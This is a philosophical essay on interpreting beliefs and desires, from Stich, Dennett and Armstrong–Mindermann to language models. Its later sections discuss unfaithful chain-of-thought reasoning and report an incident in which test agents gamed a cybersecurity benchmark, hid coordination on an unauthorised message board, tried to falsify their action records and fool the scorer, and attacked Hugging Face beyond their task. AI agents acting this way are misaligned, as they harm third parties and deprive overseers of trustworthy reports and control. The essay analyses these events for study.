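A host who assumes a guest shares his faults will often be right, because people have many faults in common. The psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird found one such fault with a puzzle about four half-covered cards. The visible halves showed, in order, a circle on the left, no circle on the left, a circle on the right, and no circle on the right. People had to say which cards they needed to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right.

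The answer is the first and fourth cards. Nothing on the hidden half of the third card could break the rule, but a circle on the left of the fourth would. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) reports that only five of the 128 university students in one group got this right. The most common answers were the first and third cards, or the first alone. Some people who had chosen only the first card then saw a circle under the cover of the fourth. Many agreed that this card broke the rule, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first. People did much better when the rule was that sealed envelopes must have a fivepenny stamp. In one experiment, 22 out of 24 got that version right.

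Results like these are awkward for Dennett, who starts from the assumption that people are rational. In a passage Stich quotes, Dennett says that when someone contradicts himself there is "no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". Dennett also wrote in 1971 that we can predict a system's malfunctions only from the physical stance. But Stich thinks the students are easy to describe as people who understood the question, wanted to answer it correctly, and believed they needed to see the first and third cards.

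In Stich's everyday example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that we still rely on the boy's rationality. We expect him to be surprised when we point out that he gave the wrong change, because he believed it was right, and embarrassed, because he doesn't want to cheat anyone. Dennett granted that we learn from experience which mistakes people tend to make, but he thought this knowledge only supplements a framework of rationality. He resisted building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief, which would be like adding a rule to chess that allows a limited number of illegal moves per game.

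Dennett is probably right that most of our predictions about the boy assume he is rational. But someone who assumed only that the students were rational would have predicted 128 correct answers. Someone who knew about earlier experiments would have predicted their answers far better by attributing a mistaken belief to them. So by Dennett's own test, the most predictive interpretation of the students includes the mistake. The experiment is evidence against requiring too much charity, but much weaker evidence against the predictive criterion.

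Dennett also suggested that natural selection would have made us good at reasoning. Stich answers with John Garcia's experiments, in which rats ate food with an unusual flavour and then received enough radiation to make them ill. After one such episode they avoided the flavour, though the food hadn't harmed them. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. A rat that wrongly avoids many safe foods may live longer than one that takes chances, so natural selection can favour a way of forming beliefs that usually produces false ones.

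Stich thinks we compare people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. We can easily attribute a mistake to someone if we can imagine making it ourselves. In one of Stich's examples, this is harder to do. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He says he remembered the instruction and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to give the order. We can't imagine failing in that way, so we suspect he is hiding something. Stich's view is close to Grandy's principle of humanity, and it allows for foolish agents as long as their foolishness is familiar to us.

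### Near enough to rational

Lewis did not require people to be perfectly rational. He thought that everyday psychology describes what beliefs and desires typically do, and that a person has them if something in the person comes close enough to doing those things. Lewis reported that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggested that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, each of them consistent, and that he used different fragments on different occasions. This explains almost everything he did while allowing for his inconsistent beliefs.

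But more than one interpretation is often near enough. Perhaps the lemonade seller wants to give the right change and makes a mistake, or perhaps he is excellent at arithmetic and likes giving people two cents too little whenever the sum is difficult. The second interpretation makes him more coherent, because he does exactly what he wants. To prefer the first, Lewis has to say that attributing a small failure of reasoning is better than attributing a very odd desire. This fits common sense, but common sense includes no formula for weighing one against the other.

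In *Interpretation and Explanation in the Human Sciences* (1993), the philosopher David Henderson proposed the principle of explicability, which Toadvine's *Hermeneutics and the Principle of Explicability* describes as a replacement for charity. It says we should attribute the beliefs and desires we can best explain, whether or not they make the person look good. An anthropologist learning an unknown language has to begin by assuming that its speakers are mostly right and consistent, because she has no other way of matching their words to the world. Once she has a rough translation, she can use what psychologists and sociologists know about how people think. If people usually make a certain mistake, she should expect these speakers to make it too.

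The principle can even count against attributing good reasoning. If a student who has never studied logic picks the first and fourth cards, that correct choice needs explaining, because very few people make it. Henderson treats surprisingly advanced beliefs the same way as surprisingly foolish ones. When an interpretation leaves something unexplained, either the translation or the psychology may be wrong, so the evidence tests both together.

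This is a good rule for studying human beings, and it gives the explanatory criterion some content without requiring much charity, since an explanation of the students' answers need not cite a good reason for them. But we can use the rule only if we already have generalisations about human psychology, and psychologists arrived at theirs by interpreting people. They say that many people reason badly about cards, rather than that many people enjoy giving wrong answers. If the two descriptions always predict the same behaviour, we can't choose between them by appealing to generalisations that already assume the first.

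### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. The usual methods assume that people choose the best option, perhaps with some random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption and asked what one could infer from behaviour alone.

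The model has three parts. A policy lists what the agent does in every possible situation. A reward function assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 that represents how much the agent wants to do it. A planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. It covers everything between wanting and acting, including false beliefs, bad arithmetic and weakness of will. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then the pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour when p(R) = π.

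They then proved that every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward function is. So even someone who could predict everything an agent would ever do could not rule out any hypothesis about what it wants. The conflicting interpretations of Karl at least agreed that he maximised expected utility, but without that restriction, his behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

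Suppose the boy at the lemonade stand can give each customer either the right change or two cents too little. He gives the right change when the sum is easy and too little when it is hard. At least five pairs produce this behaviour. Each cell in the table shows the reward for giving the right change, followed by the reward for giving too little.

| Interpretation | Easy sum | Hard sum | How he chooses |
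|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to give the right change but gets hard sums wrong | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Higher reward if the sum is easy, lower if it is hard |
| He wants exactly what he does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always the higher reward |
| He wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Right change if the sum is easy, too little if it is hard, whatever the rewards |
| He hates exactly what he does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always the lower reward |
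| He wants to avoid giving the right change | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lower reward if the sum is easy, higher if it is hard |

The second, third and fourth rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. We can construct them for any agent by copying its behaviour into the rewards or the planner. The fifth row reverses both parts of the first. All the rewards change sign, and the new planner responds to any rewards as the old one would have responded to their opposites. The two reversals cancel, so the boy does the same thing.

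Further observation won't help, because a policy already specifies what the agent does in every situation. If the boy blushes when we point out his mistake, we can add to the second row that he wanted to blush.

### Why the simplest pair is not the sensible one

Several of these interpretations look contrived, but preferring simpler ones may not exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything the boy would do is 1,000 bits long. Any compatible pair becomes a program for his behaviour once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the rewards. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the pair must be at least 990 bits long. We can write the pair in the third row by taking the program for his behaviour and adding a short instruction to ignore the rewards, which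 are all zero. If that also takes 10 bits, the pair is at most 1,010 bits long, within 20 bits of the shortest possible. Similar reasoning applies to the second and fourth rows.

The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to produce the same behaviour and also specify which parts of that behaviour are mistakes and how large each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of the participants' social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would need to include how much of each price was due to the bias. The behaviour doesn't determine this, so the account must contain further information.

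That part of the argument is a conjecture, but the result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on it. Adding two minus signs barely changes the length of a program, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the boy wants to give the right change or to avoid giving it.

Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, but they would already have to know which pair was sensible. Looking for the simplest rewards doesn't help, because those are zero everywhere. Looking for the simplest planner doesn't help either, because it would make the boy want whatever he does. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count how long a program takes to run, and found that degenerate pairs still do well.

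### Mistakes and unusual desires

Two assumptions are enough to pick out the sensible interpretation from the table. The first is that the boy is good at easy sums, so when the sum is easy he would choose whatever he wanted more. This excludes the last three rows. The second is that he wants the same thing from every sale. This excludes the second row, where he wants to give the right change only if the sum is easy. We need both assumptions. If we assumed instead that he was good at all sums, we would have to conclude that he likes giving too little change when the sum is hard.

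Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone. People often agree about who has made a mistake, so they must share many of these assumptions, but not all. For example, Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same actions, and people sometimes change their minds about whether one of their own choices was rational.

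In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win the money and is going by the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and takes his confidence to mean that he has the tens. Her rewards in the two cases are opposites, and she is reasonable in both. Knowing whether she is better at judging cards or people would help us decide between these explanations. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but that is informative only if we assume she will then act on what she wants.

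People want to know what others want so that they can help them, not only to predict what they will do. The choice between these interpretations therefore matters, though a defender of the predictive criterion might say it doesn't, since they all predict the same behaviour. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares them to two physical theories that agree about every possible observation, either of which we could use for prediction. But how we could help the boy depends on which interpretation is right. If he is bad at arithmetic, we could give him a calculator. If he likes giving too little change when the sum is hard, a calculator is no use to him, and if he always wants to avoid giving the right change, we could make the easy sums harder.

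Later researchers have tested how much an interpreter needs to assume. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn how simulated agents with known biases plan. In one method, they assumed that an agent was close to rational and adjusted from there. In another, they assumed they knew what the agent wanted in some tasks and used those tasks to learn how it planned. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the researchers had to use an approximate model of planning, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that even a small error about how someone chooses can lead to an arbitrarily large error about what they want, though they also found conditions under which the second error stays in proportion to the first.

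So we have to assume something about the agent's abilities or reasons, but the assumption can be much weaker than Williams's. We could interpret the boy without assuming that he is as reasonable as his behaviour allows. The theorem also doesn't settle whether such assumptions only help us discover what an agent wants or partly determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if there is a true reward function that an observer might fail to find. An interpretationist would say that the correct assumptions are part of what makes it true that the boy wants to give the right change.

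### Minds unlike ours

We know roughly what children are good at and what they want, but we might know neither about an alien. Williams has remarked that to do alien psychology we would need an account of alien rationality. This could simply mean that aliens have different needs and evidence. If they fed on the minerals in mud, they would have good reason to want mud, by standards that apply to us too.

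It could also mean that what counts as reasonable is different for aliens, which is a much harder idea to use. A standard of rationality that maps what an alien wants to what it should do is itself a planner. If we could choose the standard to fit the alien's behaviour, we could interpret the alien as wanting anything. We would need to discover its standard another way, perhaps from how its abilities evolved or how it corrects its own mistakes. But to recognise a correction, we would already have to know something about what the alien was trying to do.

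Stich doubts that we have such standards even for frogs. When a fly passes, should a frog believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will bring it something tasty? He thinks we don't really know what the question means. On his own account, we describe a creature's beliefs by comparing them with ours, so the stranger its reasoning is, the less we can say about what it believes. He accepts that we can't describe very exotic creatures in this way. This seems more plausible as a limit on our descriptions than as a reason to deny that the creatures have beliefs, since they might understand one another well.

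Anthropologists have faced a milder version of this problem. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s, reported that they thought a man inherited witchcraft from his father. It seemed to follow that if one man was a witch, all the men in his clan were too. The Azande didn't accept this conclusion, and the inconsistency didn't trouble them when Evans-Pritchard pointed it out. He thought this was irrational. The philosopher Peter Winch replied that Evans-Pritchard was pressing a question that didn't interest the Azande and judging them by the standards of European science.

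None of these verdicts fits everything the Azande did. A healer gave Evans-Pritchard two reasons for chewing some of the bark and grass he was giving to a sick boy. If the boy died, nobody could accuse the healer of giving him bad medicine. He had also asked the bark to make him belch if the boy was going to recover. We can easily understand the first reason because any doctor might worry about complaints, but to understand the second we need to know much more about what the Azande believed.

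Browning and Theunissen (2026) argue in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* that language models raise the same puzzle, because they are impressive yet behave in ways that seem irrational. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed for studying other cultures, which allow different kinds of explanation for different purposes. They think these approaches help us recognise when behaviour really is irrational and is better explained in non-rational terms.

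Language models that could write working computer programs used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". These models receive text in chunks that are usually several letters long, so they lack a reader's direct access to a word's spelling. That explains the mistake better than any belief about the word, such as that it has two r's, and it leads us to expect similar mistakes with other words.

This is sensible advice about which explanation to look for, but it doesn't settle what a model believes when an explanation in terms of beliefs and one in terms of mechanism are both useful. Stich's comparison with ourselves can also mislead us about language models. They learned from text that people wrote, so their mistakes can look like ours even when the causes are different. For example, we can usually assume that a child who miscounts the letters in a word saw them, but a language model usually receives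 text in chunks of several letters.

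## Do an AI system's stated reasons show why it acted?

Psychologists have long known that people's explanations of their own actions can be sensible and still be wrong. A language model asked why it did something will usually give a sensible answer, but that answer may also be wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

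In another of their studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version that left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, and the omission made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. But 86% of those who had read the passage said it had made the scene more moving, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would.

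Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause a response of that kind. Observers can make the same judgment, which is why their guesses were so close to what the subjects said, even when both were wrong. On this view, someone who explains her own choice is interpreting herself and has little advantage over an observer.

The stocking study is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that the study confuses a decision with its causes. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and thought the last one felt softest, but not know that seeing it last made it feel that way. Introspection may never have been a way to find that out.

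People also do much better when asked how they weighed things they were attending to. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues studied choices between options that differ in several respects, such as flats with different rents and sizes. They worked out from each person's choices how much weight each attribute received, and compared this with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the study. Between a third and a half of the participants also correctly identified the whole method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as would be expected from guessing. So people seem to know a good deal about how they use the considerations they have in mind, but much less about influences they never thought of as considerations.

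### Three tests of a stated reason

Suppose a language model reads a description of a patient, answers that he probably has heart disease, and gives his age as the reason. We could test this in at least three ways:

- **Prediction:** someone who has read the reason should be better at predicting what the model will answer about other patients.
- **Intervention:** if we change the patient's age and nothing else, the answer should change, or at least become less likely.
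- **Computation:** the patient's age should play the part in the model's processing that the stated reason gives it.

AI researchers call a stated reason faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the behaviour. Only the computation test checks this directly, but it is the hardest to carry out, so most studies use one of the other two. Both can give the wrong result. An intervention may leave the answer unchanged because another reason produces the same answer, just as the woman who wanted coffee would have crossed the road anyway to see her brother. A stated reason can also be very useful for predicting behaviour without describing anything the model did.

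*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, gives an example of this. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers had also traced the activity inside the model that led to the answer, and found two processes running in parallel, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

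The model's account of its method fails only the computation test. It easily passes the prediction test, because anyone who adds by carrying will predict the model's answer to every sum it gets right. It passes a simple intervention test too, since changing 59 to 58 changes the answer to 94, as it would if the model were carrying.

A defender of the predictive criterion could use the model's mistakes to work out how it adds. Someone who forgets to carry will say that 36 + 59 is 85, but won't make that mistake with 32 + 41, where there is nothing to carry. A model that relies on a rough estimate could be off by ten on either sum. This is a good reply for a model that makes mistakes, but it doesn't help with one that always adds correctly.

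Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic. If so, the model drew on common explanations of arithmetic, much as the people who chose stockings drew on common ideas about why anyone likes a stocking.

But the example doesn't show that the model was wrong about its reason for answering 95. Carrying the one is a method of finding the sum. Asked why it said 95, the model could have replied that 95 is the sum of 36 and 59, and nothing the researchers found inside the model is evidence against that. People are often in the same position. You can know you stopped your car because the light was red without knowing how you recognise red.

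### Planted hints

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these written steps can help produce the answer, because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones. To find out whether they do, researchers have altered the steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early experiment on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If the model gives the same answer when half the steps are missing, it probably didn't need the missing steps.

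Even if the model does use the steps it writes down, it may leave out something else that affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another Anthropic paper from 2025, tested for this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C. In cases where a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was there, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

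Like the people who chose the stockings on the right, these models often gave plausible reasons for their answers and left out what had decided them. But the hint might have led a model to look for arguments for C, and the arguments it found might then have helped produce the answer. In that case, the reasons it gave were true but incomplete.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found signs that models' stated reasons can leave things out even when the questions are ordinary ones without hints. It looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to two questions that needed opposite answers. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one thing is bigger than another, and yes again when the two are swapped, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be bad, and the pattern suggests that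 something other than the arguments favoured the answer yes. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

All these results come from models that are now well out of date, and the experiments have become harder to repeat. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that hint tests work only on models that are influenced by hints, and newer models are influenced less and less. If a model ignores a professor's opinion, its failure to mention that opinion is no evidence of how honestly it reports the influences that do affect it. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

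### Do explanations help with prediction?

Mayne and colleagues used the prediction test instead. They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and bank customers from public datasets, along with a set of moral dilemmas, and asked a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether the patient had heart disease. Each model also explained its answer. The researchers then found a second case in the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two respects. Five other models tried to predict the original model's answer for the second case, once without seeing its explanation of the first answer and once after reading it. The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases.

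To score an explanation, they measured how much of the possible improvement it produced:

score = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% of the time with them, they gain 9 points out of a possible 30, so the score is 30%. A score of 100% would mean they predicted every answer correctly with the explanations, and a negative score would mean the explanations made their predictions worse.

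Every model's explanations helped, removing between 11% and 36.5% of the predictors' mistakes. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used human readers as well as models to make the predictions, and according to Mayne and colleagues it also found that explanations helped.

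But an outsider's explanation might have helped just as much, as Nisbett and Wilson would have pointed out. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The other model had no information about how the first had reached its answer, so its explanation could only offer reasons why someone might give that answer.

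| Family of models | Score with own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems right, and it goes against the most pessimistic reading of Nisbett and Wilson. However, the other model's explanations were 88% to 95% as useful. Explanations helped mostly by giving a plausible reason for the answer, which doesn't require knowing what went on inside the model.

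Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, which is close to applying the predictive criterion to explanations. By this definition, the outsider's explanations are nearly as faithful as the model's own, though they don't report anything about the model's reasoning. A low score also doesn't prove that an explanation is false. If a model answers somewhat at random, its explanation could be true of one answer but not help predict the next. Repeated runs of two of the models suggested that randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

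Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

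If GPT-5.2 had acted on its principle, it would have gone straight both times. The pedestrians' sex seems to have made the difference, and the principle seems only to have made the first choice sound better. But the researchers recorded just one answer to each version, so some of this could be chance. They also found little sign that models were generally hiding prejudices. When models predicted people's incomes, for example, their explanations were most misleading about the effects of education and occupation, and no more misleading than usual about race or sex. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

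None of these models had much to gain by misreporting its reasons. Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results hold when a model does.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the agents were trying to get the solutions to their tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated this explanation, which is the obvious one.

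A month later, three outside investigators judged instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other on a message board they weren't supposed to have.

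To pass a task, an agent had to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag by exploiting a specific weakness in a program. Within hours of setting up the message board, and more than two days before the main attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without exploiting that weakness. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra made the same point, noting that the agents kept working together after they had the answers and turned to the scoring system.

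The agents went on because they thought the flag wasn't enough. Their instructions said that they would fail if they got it any other way, and a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to expect an automated scorer to check the record of what they had done. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had. The investigators' explanation therefore depends on attributing a false belief to the agents, whose behaviour would make very little sense without it.

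The belief also explains several other things the agents did. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent whose record showed the flag too early. They called agents that had already seen it "poisoned". These warnings are probably the best evidence for the belief, since someone trying to steal the answers wouldn't tell others to avoid seeing them. At least a fifth of the agents also showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. For two days before the attack, most activity on the message board was devoted to projects for fooling the scorer, one of which led to the search for information at Hugging Face.

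The investigators also had an AI model classify the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model found that 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

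These numbers are weaker evidence than the agents' conduct. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's record to copy its solution, or to see how the scorer had treated it. Even an agent that already had the flag could have used a worked solution, which might have shown how to get the flag in the approved way. But many agents were confident that their tasks had no such solution, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

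There is some reason to trust what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. They worked hard to disguise their actions, but they discussed cheating quite openly in their reasoning. One of them asked itself, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" People are often more candid in writing that they don't expect others to read. Still, the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had other motives they didn't write down.

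The scorer explanation does well on the prediction test, since it leads us to expect the warnings and the falsified records as well as the attack. Nobody has put it to the intervention test. An obvious experiment would be to tell similar agents that no one will check how they got the flag, and see whether they still look for information about the scorer. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI had deactivated and made inaccessible before the investigators arrived, so they could not run it again or examine its internals.

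Readers also disagreed about how reasonable the agents' false belief was. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* commented that the agents had "confabulated" the scorer. Another replied that the published code for ExploitGym includes exactly this kind of check, so the agents had made a reasonable but wrong guess. The first reader agreed.

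### Better reasons than the real ones

The investigators' argument relies on a modest form of charity. They assumed that agents which already had the answers wouldn't go to great lengths to steal them, so the investigators looked for something else the agents might want. This only requires the agents to be fairly good at choosing means to their ends. It doesn't make them look good in any other way, since on this interpretation they were trying to cheat and hide it.

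The agents had orders to hack one thing, and their reasoning counts against the more generous interpretation that they honestly misunderstood what else they could hack. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, and the investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

Even a modestly charitable interpretation may give the agents too much credit. The investigators say that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours beforehand, over 90% joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The goal of learning about the scorer may well explain why agents attacked Hugging Face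 at all, but some may have joined mostly because the others had.

The same doubt applies to the agents that seemed unselfish. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and wrote that this would be altruistic or would help their peers. They may have cared about the other agents. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and one agent considering such an experiment wrote, "We should obey collective." Helping one's peers is a better reason than doing what one is told, so an interpreter who looks for the best available reason will choose it, whether or not the agent acted on it.

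DeVita makes a more general complaint in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. We could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to find and clean up the dust in a flat, but this coherent story wouldn't correspond to anything real in the machine. DeVita concludes that we should describe AI systems without psychological terms. That seems too strong for agents like these, because it would be hard to explain why they warned each other about the flags without mentioning what they expected the scorer to do. But the vacuum cleaner does show that a story can make sense of behaviour without being true.

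Williams can answer part of this worry. His principle requires us to interpret an agent as being as reasonable as possible given everything it would do, not only what we have seen it do. If we know only that GPT-5.2 went straight on, the most charitable interpretation is that it acted on the principle it gave. Once we know that it swerves when the men and women change places, its behaviour no longer supports that interpretation. Similarly, if the shopper who praises the knit of the right-hand stockings chooses a different pair when we move them to the left, her choices no longer support the reason she gave. In these cases, the mistake comes from applying charity to too little evidence.

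This doesn't help when two reasons would lead to the same behaviour in every case, and it is little help to investigators who have six days and can't run the model again. The investigators also had so much to read that they relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warned that its summaries might give an "overly charitable picture". In one case, an agent had submitted malicious material to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another analysis agent replied that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

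Under Grandy's principle of humanity, we interpret an agent by asking what we would have thought and wanted in its place. This works well between people because they have so much in common. An AI model interpreting a copy of itself has even more in common with its subject, and may find it easy to understand why the subject acted as it did. That could make its predictions better than ours, but it could also lead the model to accept a bad excuse if it would have given the same one.

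## Can looking inside an AI system settle what it believes and wants?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on what the agents did and wrote, because OpenAI had already deactivated the model behind most of them. With access to that model, they could have recorded every number it computed as it joined the attack, but they would still have had to work out which numbers, if any, amounted to wanting to learn about the scorer.

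*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) proposes a research programme for answering such questions. Interpretability research tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand, and propositional interpretability does so by attributing beliefs, goals and other propositional attitudes to them. Its long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a second system examines an AI system and lists its attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and endlessly many similar things. Chalmers would settle for logging the most important attitudes, or those active at the time.

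A list of the concepts active in a system would not be enough to show what it believes and wants. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition is not enough, since a system that represents banks often denying loans to a certain group might believe that this happens or have it as a goal. Chalmers would also like the log to show which attitudes led to which others. In the case of the woman who had two good reasons to cross the road and acted on only one, that would show which one she acted on.

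### Why start from the inside?

Thought logging is a version of the problem of Karl, and Chalmers prefers the way Lewis posed it. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, while Lewis's knows all the physical facts and can use what goes on inside Karl as evidence. For an AI system, Chalmers would start from the computational facts and any relevant facts about its environment. The computational facts include the system's inputs, outputs and history, as well as its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes in response to a particular input). Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his task in practice because nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers can know nearly all the equivalent facts about a language model.

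This puts them where Lewis's interpreter began. They still need principles that connect the computational facts to attitudes, and Chalmers accepts that nobody has a complete set. Most theories of what a state represents appeal to information, use or both. A state represents cats by the information test if it reliably occurs when cats are around, and by the use test if it makes the system behave in ways appropriate to cats. The information test works well for perception but badly for abstract ideas such as democracy. The use test works better for abstract ideas but often leaves it unclear exactly what a state represents.

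Chalmers thinks a purely computational description will often predict a system's behaviour better than its beliefs and goals would, so prediction isn't his main reason for attributing beliefs and goals to it. He says a computational description wouldn't explain why the system acted as it did, and would miss generalisations, as Dennett's Martians did.

### What the methods leave out

Researchers use causal tracing to look for the part of a model that makes it give a particular answer. The language model GPT-J continues the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Outside the final layer, restoring certain activations in a middle layer did the most to bring "Paris" back. When the researchers altered that layer so that the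 model answered "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

That looks like a change of belief, but the altered model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also handles only one fact at a time, which the researchers must choose beforehand, and it doesn't currently find goals or credences.

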